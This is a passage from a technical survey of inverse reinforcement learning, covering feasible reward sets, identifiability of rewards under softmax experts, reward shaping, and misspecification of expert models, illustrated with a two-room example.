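For given P and γ, the feasible reward set contains all rewards under which π_E is optimal from every state. A score table is correct if every action the expert takes has the highest score in its state. The feasible reward set is exactly the set of rewards that B produces from correct score tables.

Suppose r is feasible, and let Q be its optimal action-value function. The expert is optimal under r, so every action it takes in a state has the highest value in Q for that state. Q is therefore a correct table, and r = B(Q). Conversely, let q be any correct table and let r = B(q). By the one-to-one property, q is the optimal action-value function of r. The expert takes only actions with the highest value in q, so it is optimal under r.

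P and γ enter only through B, so changing the world leaves the set of scores unchanged but changes the set of rewards that B maps it to. In the example, the sets of rewards for the two worlds overlap but are not identical. The table −1, 1, 3, −1, computed for P′, also makes the expert's buttons optimal in P. But the table 0, 0, 2, 0, computed for P, does not make them optimal in P′, because there button a leads from room 1 to room 2, where a reward of 2 is available. In room 1, a is therefore worth 4/3 and the expert's b only 2/3. If an expert acts on the same reward in several worlds, that reward must satisfy the conditions of all of them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this by choosing the dynamics in which to observe the expert.

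For a deterministic expert, the feasible rewards form a convex cone, just as the correct tables do. The highest score in s′ in a correct table is always q(s′, π_E(s′)), so we can replace the maximum in the formula with this term. B is then linear on the correct tables, so it maps their convex cone to another convex cone.

*Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the inverse Bellman operator as the one-to-one map. To make the two problems equivalent, the paper redefines both using what it calls the set-policy framework. Geist, a co-author, sets out such a framework in a French habilitation thesis, *Contrôle optimal et apprentissage automatique, applications aux interactions homme-machine* (2016). A set-policy assigns each state a non-empty set of actions instead of one action or a list of probabilities. The expert's set-policy contains the actions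 the expert takes, and the optimal set-policy of a reward contains every action that is optimal under that reward.

The usual definition of IRL requires only that the expert's set lie inside the optimal set of the recovered reward. Geist considers this too weak, because actions that the expert avoids for good reason may also be optimal under that reward. The thesis offers two stricter definitions. In exact IRL, the optimal set equals the expert's set in every state. In relaxed IRL, the optimal set need only lie inside the expert's set. If the expert is optimal under its true reward, its set lies inside the optimal set of that reward, so every action optimal under a relaxed solution is also optimal under the true reward.

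Under these definitions, B gives a one-to-one correspondence between the score tables whose highest-scoring actions are exactly those in a given set-policy and the rewards whose optimal actions are exactly those same actions. Finding such a table is a classification problem, so Geist concludes that classification and IRL are in bijection.

The bijection is between scores and rewards, however, and different scores can produce the same policy. The scores 1, 2, 2, 1 reproduce the expert's buttons just as well as 1, 2, 4, 1, but in world P they give the rewards 0, 1, 1, 0 instead of 0, 0, 2, 0. The expert's choices don't determine which table a classifier learns, though its loss or restricted form may favour one. The small error bound for B doesn't resolve this, because the classifier's scores can be far from the expert's true action-values. The equivalence therefore gives a method for producing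 a feasible reward, but that reward may not be the expert's.

The same construction works for an entropy-regularised expert if λ log Σ_a exp(q(s,a)/λ) replaces the maximum. *IQ-Learn* (2021) proves a similar one-to-one correspondence for any fixed policy, and *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses one between rewards and the values of always following π_E.

### A value for each state and a shortfall for each action

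A score table mixes two kinds of information, how good a state is and how much worse some actions are than the best one. Writing them separately gives a second description of the feasible set. Let V(s) be the highest score in state s, and let A(s,a) = V(s) − q(s,a) be the shortfall of action a. The shortfall is never negative, and it is zero for every action the expert takes. Substituting q = V − A into the inverse Bellman operator gives

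r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) V(s′) − A(s,a).

Any V, combined with any A that meets the two conditions, gives a feasible reward, and every feasible reward arises this way. In the example, V is 2 in room 1 and 4 in room 2, and the shortfalls are 1 for (1,a) and 3 for (2,b). For (2,b) in world P, the formula gives 4 − 0.5 × 2 − 3 = 0, as before.

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, use this form for undiscounted tasks with a fixed number of steps H, so γ is absent and each step has its own V and A. They call the map from V and A to r the reward mapping. When V and A can range up to the number of remaining steps, the mapping produces every feasible reward with entries between −1 and 1. It also produces some larger rewards, up to 3H in size, because each of the three terms can be as large as H.

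Zhao and colleagues learn the mapping itself, since finding one feasible reward is trivial and listing infinitely many is impossible. An estimate of the mapping covers all feasible rewards. V and A are free inputs, so the only unknowns are the expert's actions and the transition dynamics. Imitation learning supplies the expert's actions, but IRL also needs the dynamics.

This definition requires the expert to be optimal from every state, including states it never reaches. Kim and colleagues require only that the expert's occupancy measure ρ_E be optimal for the actual starting distribution p₀. In their version, a reward is feasible if some table V satisfies

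V(s) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ≥ r(s,a) for every s and a,

(1 − γ) Σ_s p₀(s) V(s) = Σ_{s,a} ρ_E(s,a) r(s,a).

The shortfall A(s,a) is the gap between the two sides of the inequality. By the flow constraints on ρ_E, the left side of the second line equals the ρ_E-weighted sum of r(s,a) + A(s,a), so the equation holds only if the weighted sum of the shortfalls is zero. Since no shortfall is negative, each must be zero at every state-action pair the expert visits. The expert's actions impose no condition on the other pairs.

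The difference is visible in world P′ when the expert starts in room 1, where it presses b and never leaves. Consider a reward of 1 for pressing b in either room and 0 for pressing a. From room 1 the expert earns 2, the most any policy can, so the reward is feasible in the sense of Kim and colleagues. But in room 2 the expert would press a, which is worth 1, although pressing b forever is worth 2, so the reward fails the test that Zhao and colleagues use. Relying only on behaviour that someone could have observed therefore makes the feasible set larger.

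### Rewards that depend only on the state

In many problems it is natural to assume that the reward depends only on the agent's state, not on its action. Ng and Russell started from such rewards in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and their feasibility condition predates the inverse Bellman operator in this literature. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive that condition from Bellman optimality.

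Let P_E be the matrix of transition probabilities under a deterministic expert's policy, with rows for current states and columns for next states. Let P_a be the same matrix for an agent that takes action a in every state. The values of the expert's policy satisfy V = r + γP_E V, so V = (I − γP_E)⁻¹ r, where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because γ is less than 1.

For the expert to be optimal, its action in each state must be at least as good as every alternative. Since r(s) is the same for all actions in s, it cancels from the comparison. Only the expected value of the next state remains, so the condition for γ greater than 0 is P_E V ≥ P_a V in every state. Inserting the formula for V gives

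(P_E − P_a)(I − γP_E)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action a,

where the inequality applies to each entry of the vector. These are linear inequalities in r, with P in every coefficient.

In world P, the expert goes from room 1 to room 2 and stays there. Its values are V(2) = 2r(2) and V(1) = r(1) + r(2). In both rooms its button leads to room 2 and the other button leads to room 1, so the condition is V(2) ≥ V(1), or

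r(2) ≥ r(1).

In world P′ the same buttons take it to room 1 and keep it there. Now V(1) = 2r(1) and V(2) = r(2) + r(1), and the condition is

r(1) ≥ r(2).

The same policy implies opposite preferences in the two worlds. Only rewards with r(1) = r(2) are feasible in both, and under those rewards every policy is optimal. An observer who knows which buttons the expert presses but not how they are wired therefore learns nothing about which room the expert prefers.

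The assumption that actions do not affect the reward can also be too strong. A different expert might press b in both rooms of world P and so walk back and forth forever. Pressing b is optimal in room 1 only if V(2) ≥ V(1), and in room 2 only if V(1) ≥ V(2). Both hold only if the rooms have equal rewards, which doesn't explain why the expert keeps walking. If rewards can depend on actions, a reward for pressing b would explain it.

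The inverse Bellman operator usually doesn't return a state-only reward either. In world P, the scores 1, 2, 4, 1 give a reward of 2 for action a in room 2 but 0 for action b there. To find a state-only reward, the learner has to consider only score tables for which the operator gives every action in a state the same reward. Which tables qualify depends on P, so the learner can no longer score the actions and bring in the dynamics as separate steps.

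### Knowing where the actions lead

With P known exactly and any correct table of scores in hand, conversion to a reward is one pass of arithmetic. In practice the observer often has to estimate P. This need not involve a full table of probabilities. If the observer sees action a lead from s to s′ once, the number

q(s,a) − γ max_{a′} q(s′,a′)

is an unbiased estimate of r(s,a), as Piot and colleagues point out. Suppose button a in room 1 were faulty and led to each room half the time. With the scores above, single observations would give either 1 − 1 = 0 or 1 − 2 = −1, and their average would approach the correct reward of −0.5.

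Errors in P can still distort the reward much more than errors in the scores. If an estimate moves a share δ of the probability from one next state to another, the reward changes by γδ times the difference between the values of the two states. In the two rooms, misplacing 10% of the probability changes a reward by 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1. But when γ = 0.99 and true rewards lie between 0 and 1, values can range from 0 to 100. Misplacing 1% of the probability can then change a reward by 0.99, almost the full range of the true rewards.

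Rewards are harder to recover for actions the expert never takes, because the demonstrations don't show where those actions lead. A recording from world P shows that b leads from room 1 to room 2 and that a keeps the expert in room 2. From these two facts and the scores, the observer can compute r(1,b) = 0 and r(2,a) = 2. The recording doesn't show where a leads from room 1 or where b leads from room 2. If each leads to one of the two rooms with certainty, r(1,a) and r(2,b) can each be 0 or −1, so four reward tables fit the same table of scores.

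One solution is to assume the worst about the rewards of untried actions. If the observer sets both unknown entries to −1, the expert's buttons are optimal no matter where the other two lead. Even if a leads from room 1 to room 2, it is worth only −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1, compared with 2 for b. In room 2, b is worth at most 1, compared with 4 for a. Zhao and colleagues use the same principle, called pessimism, and design their estimates to lie at or below the true rewards. This helps keep a learner from choosing unfamiliar actions because their rewards were overestimated, but it makes the estimates somewhat less accurate about what the expert thinks of those actions.

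*Offline Inverse RL* objects that the set Zhao and colleagues aim for is an unrealistic target for recorded data, unless the data cover the full state-action space. This objection seems right when a deterministic expert's demonstrations are the only source of information. It is weaker if the observer can experiment with the environment or has separate data on what other actions do.

A state-only reward cannot be set lower for untried actions, because it is the same whatever the agent does in that state. What the expert's choices imply about the reward therefore depends on where the rejected buttons would have led. In world P, the inference r(2) ≥ r(1) holds because they lead to room 1. If both buttons led to room 2 from either room, the recording would look the same, but the expert would have had no choice of destination and the inequality would reduce to 0 ≥ 0.

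### The zero reward and the problem of choice

Full knowledge of P removes these uncertainties but still leaves a large set of rewards to choose from. This set always includes the uninformative zero reward, because B maps a table of zeros to zero reward for any P and γ.

Excluding only the zero reward achieves little. Kim and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1, which rules out zero but still allows the same positive reward everywhere. In the two-room example, that would be 0.25 for each button in each room. Every policy then earns 0.5, so this reward is as uninformative as zero. Geist's exact and relaxed definitions rule out both rewards if the expert avoids at least one action in some state, because a constant reward would make that action optimal too.

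Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, a lecture on Ng and Russell's algorithms, describes using linear programming to choose the state-only reward that satisfies the matrix inequality and makes the expert's actions better than the alternatives by the largest total margin. The reward needs a bound, since otherwise doubling it would double the margin. Parr also describes an optional penalty on the sum of the absolute rewards, for users who want most states to have a reward of zero.

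In world P, the margin is V(2) − V(1) = r(2) − r(1) in each room, or 2(r(2) − r(1)) in total. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the program returns r(1) = −1 and r(2) = 1. It returns the same answer whether the expert's true reward for room 2 is 1 or 0.01, since both lead to the same behaviour. Raising r(2) or lowering r(1) by one unit adds 2 to the margin, so a penalty weight below 2 leaves the answer unchanged, and a weight above 2 makes the zero reward the best solution.

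Another feasible reward needs no knowledge of P and is not trivial in the same way. It gives 1 for the action the expert takes in each state and 0 for any other action. The scores 1, 2, 2, 1 lead to this reward in both worlds of the example. The highest score is 2 in either room, so where a button leads does not affect the calculation. This reward is also feasible in any MDP with a deterministic expert, because following the expert earns the maximum of 1 at every step, and later steps cannot make up for the reward lost by deviating.

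This reward passes even Geist's exact test, because only the expert's actions are optimal under it, but it contains no information beyond the policy itself. An observer can therefore find a reward that explains the expert perfectly without knowing the dynamics. The observer does need the dynamics to determine which other rewards would explain the expert, or to find a particular kind of reward, such as one that depends only on the room.

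## What the policy leaves undetermined about the reward

An entropy-regularised expert reveals more about its reward than a deterministic one does, but not enough to determine it, even if the observer knows the exact probabilities π_E(a|s), the transition dynamics P, the discount factor γ and the entropy weight λ.

### One reward for every value function

Cao and colleagues describe exactly which rewards remain. Choose any number v(s) for each state. Then exactly one reward makes π_E the expert's best policy and v its value function:

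r(s,a) = λ log π_E(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) v(s′).

No other reward can do this, because the softmax policy satisfies λ log π_E(a|s) = Q(s,a) − v(s), where Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) v(s′). Substituting Q and solving for r gives the formula.

It remains to check that this reward leads the expert to π_E whatever v is. If the next states are worth v, the formula makes each action worth λ log π_E(a|s) + v(s), so the value of state s is

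λ log Σ_a exp((λ log π_E(a|s) + v(s))/λ) = v(s) + λ log Σ_a π_E(a|s) = v(s),

because the probabilities add up to 1. So v solves the expert's Bellman equation. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, uses a contraction argument to show that this equation has only one solution, so v must be the value function. The softmax formula then returns π_E.

This formula is the same as the one for an exactly optimal expert, except that −λ log π_E(a|s) replaces the shortfall A(s,a). The policy determines the new term, so only v is still free.

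Counting unknowns also shows that the policy leaves one free number per state in the reward. The reward table has |S||A| unknown entries. The policy gives |A| − 1 independent probabilities in each state, since the last follows from the others, so it places |S|(|A| − 1) constraints on the reward. With 100 states and 5 actions, there are 400 constraints on 500 unknowns, which leaves 100 free.

One of the free numbers is harmless, because adding the same constant to every reward never changes behaviour. An observer who doesn't know λ also can't determine the scale of the reward, because doubling both λ and every reward leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

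### Three explanations of the same buttons

Suppose the expert in world P now presses its usual button, b in room 1 and a in room 2, 80% of the time and the other button 20% of the time. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, the formula gives

r(1,a) = −1.61 + 0.5 v(1)

r(1,b) = −0.22 + v(1) − 0.5 v(2)

r(2,a) = −0.22 + 0.5 v(2)

r(2,b) = −1.61 + v(2) − 0.5 v(1),

where −0.22 and −1.61 are the logarithms of 0.8 and 0.2. Three choices of v give three very different experts.

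| v(1), v(2) | r(1,a) | r(1,b) | r(2,a) | r(2,b) | What the expert likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −1.61 | its usual buttons, wherever they lead |
| 3.22, 5.99 | 0 | 0 | 2.77 | 2.77 | being in room 2 |
| 3.22, 0.45 | 0 | 2.77 | 0 | −2.77 | pressing b in room 1 but not in room 2 |

All three experts press the same buttons with the same frequencies. In the top row, the reward is λ log π_E, and the expert has no reason to plan ahead because both rooms are worth the same. Cao and colleagues argue that many maximum-entropy IRL methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted expert.

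The three rewards do agree on something. Starting from room 1, pressing a forever earns 2r(1,a), while pressing b once and then a forever earns r(1,b) + r(2,a). In every row, moving to room 2 earns 2.77 more than staying. The reason is that adding h(s) to v(s) adds h(s) − γh(s′) to the reward of each step. Along a whole path the additions are

h(s₀) − γh(s₁) + γh(s₁) − γ²h(s₂) + … = h(s₀),

which is the same for every plan that starts in s₀. The policy therefore determines how plans from the same state compare, but not how the reward is spread over their steps.

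An algorithm can always use a fixed rule to pick one reward from the set compatible with the policy. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) use least squares. They present the result as a standard representative of the set and don't suggest that it must be the expert's own reward.

### Shaping and the same result in economics

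Research on reward shaping used the cancelling sum before anyone applied it to this ambiguity. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied how to give a learning agent extra rewards as hints without changing what it should ultimately learn to do. They showed that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step, for any function Φ of the state, preserves the optimal policies of every MDP. This is called potential-based shaping, and Φ is the potential. Any two rewards in Cao and colleagues' family differ by a shaping term, with Φ equal to minus the change in v.

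Ng and his colleagues looked for changes to the reward that leave the optimal policies unchanged in every environment, whereas Cao and colleagues looked for all rewards that explain one policy in one environment. Shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity for a softmax expert in a known environment, but only part of it for an exactly optimal expert, whose policy doesn't determine how much worse the avoided actions are.

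The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar had reached much the same conclusion in 2002 for dynamic discrete choice models, which include Rust's model of bus engine replacement. As Kang restates their result, two rewards produce the same choice probabilities under the same P and γ exactly when they differ by a potential.

Magnac and Thesmar's remedy is to assume the reward of one action in each state, the anchor action. In the bus-engine problem, Kang takes replacing the engine as the anchor, with the price of a new engine treated as known. If the anchor's reward is zero, the formula for that action becomes

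v(s) = −λ log π_E(anchor|s) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,anchor) v(s′).

This has exactly one solution for v, and v determines every other reward. In the two rooms, setting the reward of button a to zero gives v(1) = 3.22 and v(2) = 0.45, the bottom row of the table.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because any softmax policy can be fitted by some reward with that anchor. For the same reason, the observer cannot detect a wrong anchor from the expert's behaviour. If the expert likes being in room 2, the anchor is wrong because pressing a there earns 2.77, not zero, but the anchored reward still fits the behaviour perfectly.

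### A second world

Observing the expert in another environment can reveal what the first one could not. Suppose the same reward governs behaviour in two worlds with dynamics P and P̃, policies π and π̃, and value functions v and ṽ. Both formulas must return the same reward:

λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) v(s′) = λ log π̃(a|s) + ṽ(s) − γ̃ Σ_{s′} P̃(s′|s,a) ṽ(s′).

This gives |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. Cao and colleagues call the pair of worlds "value-distinguishing" if the equations without the log terms,

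w(s) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ_{s′} P̃(s′|s,a) w̃(s′),

hold only when w or w̃ is constant. They prove that under this condition the two policies either determine the reward up to an added constant or have no common reward at all. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts the condition in terms of shaping: no non-trivial potential in one world may have the same effect on the reward as a potential in the other.

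Worlds P and P′ of the running example qualify. With γ = 0.5 in both, the equations for button a in the two rooms give w(1) = 2w̃(1) − w̃(2) and w(2) = 2w̃(2) − w̃(1). The equation for b in room 1 is w(1) − 0.5w(2) = 0.5w̃(1). Substituting the first two equations into this one gives 2.5w̃(1) − 2w̃(2) = 0.5w̃(1), so w̃(1) = w̃(2) and w̃ is constant.

What the observer learns depends on how the expert reacts to the crossed wires. If the expert presses the same buttons with the same frequencies in both worlds, the log terms cancel and v must be constant, so the expert likes the buttons themselves. If it switches to pressing a in room 1 and b in room 2, still 80% of the time, the only solution has v(2) − v(1) = 2.77, so the expert likes room 2. If it presses button a 80% of the time in both rooms of P′, no single reward fits both worlds, and the observer knows that some assumption is false.

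Cao and colleagues' condition is awkward to check in large problems because it refers to all possible functions w and w̃. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with an equivalent test. The test stacks the blocks (I − γP_a, I − γ̃P̃_a) for all actions into one matrix, where P_a and P̃_a are the transition matrices for action a. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. For P and P′ the rank is 3, as required.

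Passing the rank test may not be enough in practice. Cao and colleagues note that the answer is stable only if the ratio of the system's largest singular value to its second-smallest is not too large. This ratio indicates how much the calculation can magnify errors in the estimated policies and dynamics. For P and P′ it is 2. If the second world were instead a copy of P in which each button had the other's effect 1% of the time, the pair would still pass the test, but the ratio would be about 250, so small errors could dominate the result.

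The theorem also requires that the reward depend only on the state and the action. If the reward can also depend on the next state, the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) can be added to it without changing behaviour, whatever P is. Adding more worlds with the same discount factor then cannot remove this ambiguity. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow such rewards and report that doing so reveals structure that Cao and colleagues' analysis does not capture.

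Even for rewards of the simpler form, Rolland and colleagues prove that observing any number of experts is not enough to identify the reward if part of the state, such as the weather, evolves independently of the agent's actions and of everything else in the state. A farmer may love sunshine, but that preference doesn't affect any decision if no action can bring more of it. Rolland and colleagues say such variables are common in economics and finance.

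### A second discount factor or a deadline

Rolland and colleagues show that when two experts have the same reward and dynamics but different known discount factors, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the stacked differences P_a − P_{a′} between the actions' transition matrices have rank |S| − 1. World P meets this condition because its two buttons always lead to different rooms.

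An expert with γ = 0 shows why. It ignores where the buttons lead and chooses based only on immediate reward. In world P, such an expert still presses its usual buttons 80% of the time if it likes those buttons. If it likes being in room 2, it presses each button 50% of the time, because the button makes no difference to the immediate reward. With the reward in the bottom row of the table, it presses the usual button 94% of the time. The three explanations therefore predict different behavior at γ = 0, although they predicted the same behavior at γ = 0.5.

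A deadline has the same effect with a single expert, because at the last step the expert has nothing left to plan for and acts as if γ were 0. Cao and colleagues, extending a 2021 result by Kuno Kim and co-authors, give conditions under which a known deadline identifies a reward that does not change over time. If the outcome of every action is certain, it is enough that the expert can stay in its starting state for a step, can reach every state from there within d steps, and acts for at least d + 1 steps. In world P, two steps are enough.

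These remedies use assumptions in place of the missing data. The observer has to know the discount factors or the deadline, and assume that two people, or one person at two times, want the same things.

### Restricting the reward

An observer who can watch only one expert in one world can instead rule out some rewards in advance. The most common restriction is that the reward depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues show that such a reward exists exactly when some v makes the future account for all of the expert's preferences between actions:

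λ log(π_E(a|s)/π_E(a₀|s)) = γ Σ_{s′} (P(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a₀)) v(s′) for every s and a,

where a₀ is any fixed action. In world P, both rooms require 0.5(v(2) − v(1)) = log 4, so v(2) − v(1) = 2.77 and the expert likes room 2. In P′, the same frequencies imply that it likes room 1 by the same amount.

Often no state-only reward can explain the expert's policy. If the expert pressed a in room 2 only 70% of the time, the rooms would require different values of v(2) − v(1), and the observer could reject the restriction to state-only rewards. A successful fit is weaker evidence, because an expert in world P that simply likes pressing its usual buttons would also pass the test, and the observer would wrongly conclude that it likes room 2.

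When a state-only reward exists, it is unique up to a constant if and only if every function v that has the same expected next value for all actions in each state is constant. This condition can fail even when the actions lead to different places. For example, suppose there are three rooms, and one button always leads to room 2 while the other leads to room 1 or room 3 with equal chance. If rooms 1, 2 and 3 have values 0, 1 and 2, both buttons have an expected next value of 1, so the expert's choices cannot show whether it values the rooms this way.

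For worlds where each action's outcome is certain, Cao and colleagues give a simpler condition. Two states are linked if both can be reached in one step from the same state, and the reward is identifiable if and only if such links connect all the states. They present this as a correction to a 2018 result by Justin Fu and co-authors, which was imprecise about the role of actions. A world that alternates between day states and night states does not meet the condition. Adding c to the reward of every day state and subtracting c/γ from that of every night state changes no decision, because each night's subtraction, once discounted, cancels the previous day's addition.

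Another restriction makes the reward a weighted sum of known features. Rolland and colleagues extend their rank test to this case and find that fewer features make identification easier. If no combination of the features produces a constant reward, passing the test determines the reward completely, including its additive constant.

Rewards that change over time make the problem worse, because v is then free at every step. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) look for simple rewards within this larger set. One of their methods finds the reward that switches least often. It works backwards from the final step, extending the current period for as long as one unchanging reward can explain the policy, and then starts a new period. They prove that this greedy procedure is optimal and runs in polynomial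 time. Their other method looks for rewards built from as few unknown features as possible. This means minimising the rank of a matrix, a hard problem that they replace with a convex approximation.

The algorithm recovers accurate rewards in the gridworld examples, but minimizing the number of switches does not always determine a unique reward, because within each period the algorithm may choose any reward that fits. The assumption must also be true of the expert, and it is not true of a person whose wishes change a little every day.

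### Several imperfect demonstrators

Demonstrators who make mistakes can also narrow down the reward if the observer has some idea of how bad the mistakes are. Kim and colleagues give each demonstrator k a declared bound ε_k on how far its expected reward falls short of the best possible. With ρ_k as its occupancy measure, a reward is feasible if

max_ρ Σ_{s,a} ρ(s,a) r(s,a) − Σ_{s,a} ρ_k(s,a) r(s,a) ≤ ε_k for every k.

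Each demonstrator adds a constraint, so the feasible set cannot grow. Kim and colleagues prove that it strictly shrinks if a new demonstrator spends a share α of its time on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, and the bound on its loss is below α/n, where n is the number of pairs visited before. The set shrinks because the new demonstrator rules out the reward that is 1/n on each of the n visited pairs and zero elsewhere. Every earlier demonstrator is optimal under this reward, but the new one loses α/n, which exceeds its bound.

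None of the demonstrators has to be nearly optimal. Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcut portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. They measured how far the truly optimal behaviour falls short under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 random maps. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. A maximum-entropy method barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it treats frequent behaviour as good even when every demonstrator makes mistakes. When the demonstrators became steadily more skilled, the shortfall fell from 0.428 to 0.002, compared with 0.594 to 0.330 for the maximum-entropy method.

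A constant reward has a shortfall of zero, so a low shortfall is limited evidence that a recovered reward is correct. A constant reward also satisfies every demonstrator's constraint, so more data of this kind cannot rule it out. Kim and colleagues avoid it by choosing the feasible reward that most favours the demonstrators over a poor baseline policy.

In their language-model experiment, Kim and colleagues used a measure on which a constant reward cannot score well. Each of five demonstrators knew one of five arithmetic tools and called the others incorrectly. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to score responses, then checked how often it scored the best response above a nearly correct one. A constant reward would get 50% on this measure. Their method got 63.7% with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five, while the maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3%.

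The approach depends on the declared bounds. A bound that is too tight can exclude the true reward, while one that is too loose excludes very little. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unavailable in practice and suggest tuning them like any other setting. But a demonstrator's bound is a claim about how rational the demonstrator is, which can't be determined from the demonstrations.

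### When the expert's rationality is unknown

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the expert turns its reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They call the mapping from reward to policy a planner, p, which contains all of a person's reasoning, biases and errors. The observer sees the policy π = p(R) and has to work out both p and the reward R.

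If the planner is also unknown, the reward cannot be recovered without further assumptions. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy when given that reward, for instance one that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. The expert who presses b in room 1 and a in room 2 of world P may want to be in room 2 and plan well, or it may want to avoid room 2 and always choose the worst plan available. These two experts behave identically in every world, including P′, so the extra environments that helped with the softmax expert do not help here.

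A wrong guess about the reward can lead to a policy that performs badly. A policy's regret is the best achievable total reward minus the total the policy gets. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and co-authors that, for any policy an assistant might follow, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest possible. The bound comes from pairing a reward R with its negative −R. The policy's total under −R is the negative of its total under R, so its two regrets add up to the gap between the best and worst totals under R. At least one of the regrets must therefore be half of that gap or more.

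A natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They consider three degenerate explanations:

- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of zero
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each action in π and 0 for any other
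- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward

A short program can build each of the degenerate explanations from the policy. Any correct explanation also contains the policy, since applying the planner to the reward produces it. So in any reasonable programming language, the degenerate explanations are within a small constant of the shortest possible length. For the same reason, reversing the signs of both planner and reward hardly changes an explanation's length.

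Armstrong and Mindermann prove these statements for languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. They argue, but do not prove, that the explanation people would accept is much longer than the degenerate ones. Their reasons are that human biases take a lot of detail to specify, that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to separate goals from errors despite centuries of trying. The argument is plausible, but their main conclusion doesn't depend on it. Even if the true explanation were among the shortest, its reversed version would be about as short, and maximizing the reward in that version would mean doing the opposite of what the person wants.

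They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want or what counts as a mistake, and that these cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. People often agree when they judge each other's goals and errors, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

### Learning or correcting the model of the expert

Some researchers have responded by adding the missing information. In 2019, Rohin Shah and co-authors tried learning the planner from data. Armstrong and Mindermann, who call this a promising first try, describe two versions: one starts from a nearly rational planner and adjusts it, and the other learns the planner by supervision. The impossibility result applies to neither, because both use assumptions or data beyond the behaviour to be explained. Skalse and Abate similarly note that the impossibility theorems concern learning the planner and reward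 at the same time from a single stream of behaviour, whereas Shah and co-authors learn them in separate steps. The 2019 study reported serious practical difficulties.

Other researchers build known human biases into the model by hand. Owain Evans and co-authors modelled people who discount the future hyperbolically, giving too much weight to the present, and Singh and co-authors modelled people who are sensitive to risk. In 2021 Chan and co-authors tested many models from behavioural psychology and found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the model improves.

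No model of the expert will be exactly right, so it matters how wrong the model can be before the inferred reward becomes useless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyzes which departures from its assumptions each standard model can tolerate. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the size of the resulting errors and conclude that a very mild departure can lead to a very large error in the reward.

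Suppose an expert follows the softmax formula with λ = 1 and would press the wrong button once in 10,000 times, which implies a gap of 9.2 between the values of the two buttons. If its finger also slips, so that it presses the wrong button once in 100 times, an observer who doesn't know about the slips infers a gap of 4.6. The slips change fewer than 1% of the presses but halve the inferred gap.

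Assuming the wrong discount factor also distorts the inferred reward. For the 80% expert in world P, the state-only reward is higher in room 2 by (log 4)/γ. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 when the expert has γ = 0.5 infers a difference of 1.54 instead of 2.77, but still identifies the preferred room correctly.

If the expert is mistaken about the wiring, an observer can infer the opposite of its real preference. Suppose the expert wants to be in room 2 and believes the wiring follows P when it actually follows P′. It presses b in room 1 and a in room 2, and mostly ends up in room 1. An observer who assumes that the expert understands the wiring concludes that it prefers room 1. A program that only copies the expert's button presses repeats the mistake, but it doesn't infer a wrong goal, because it doesn't have to explain why the expert pressed them.

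## Algorithms that pass between policies and rewards

Every IRL algorithm has to use the transition dynamics at some point and return one of the many rewards that fit the expert's behaviour. The classic algorithms use the dynamics in every round of a search. Later ones use them once, before, during or after training a classifier. Behavioural cloning doesn't use them, but a cloned policy also implies a reward.

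### Solving a decision problem in every round

Classic IRL starts from demonstrations, a list of features φ and a way to solve the MDP for any reward. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018) describes the usual loop. The learner picks weights w, computes the optimal policy for the reward w·φ and estimates that policy's feature totals. It then uses the difference between these totals and the expert's to choose the next w.

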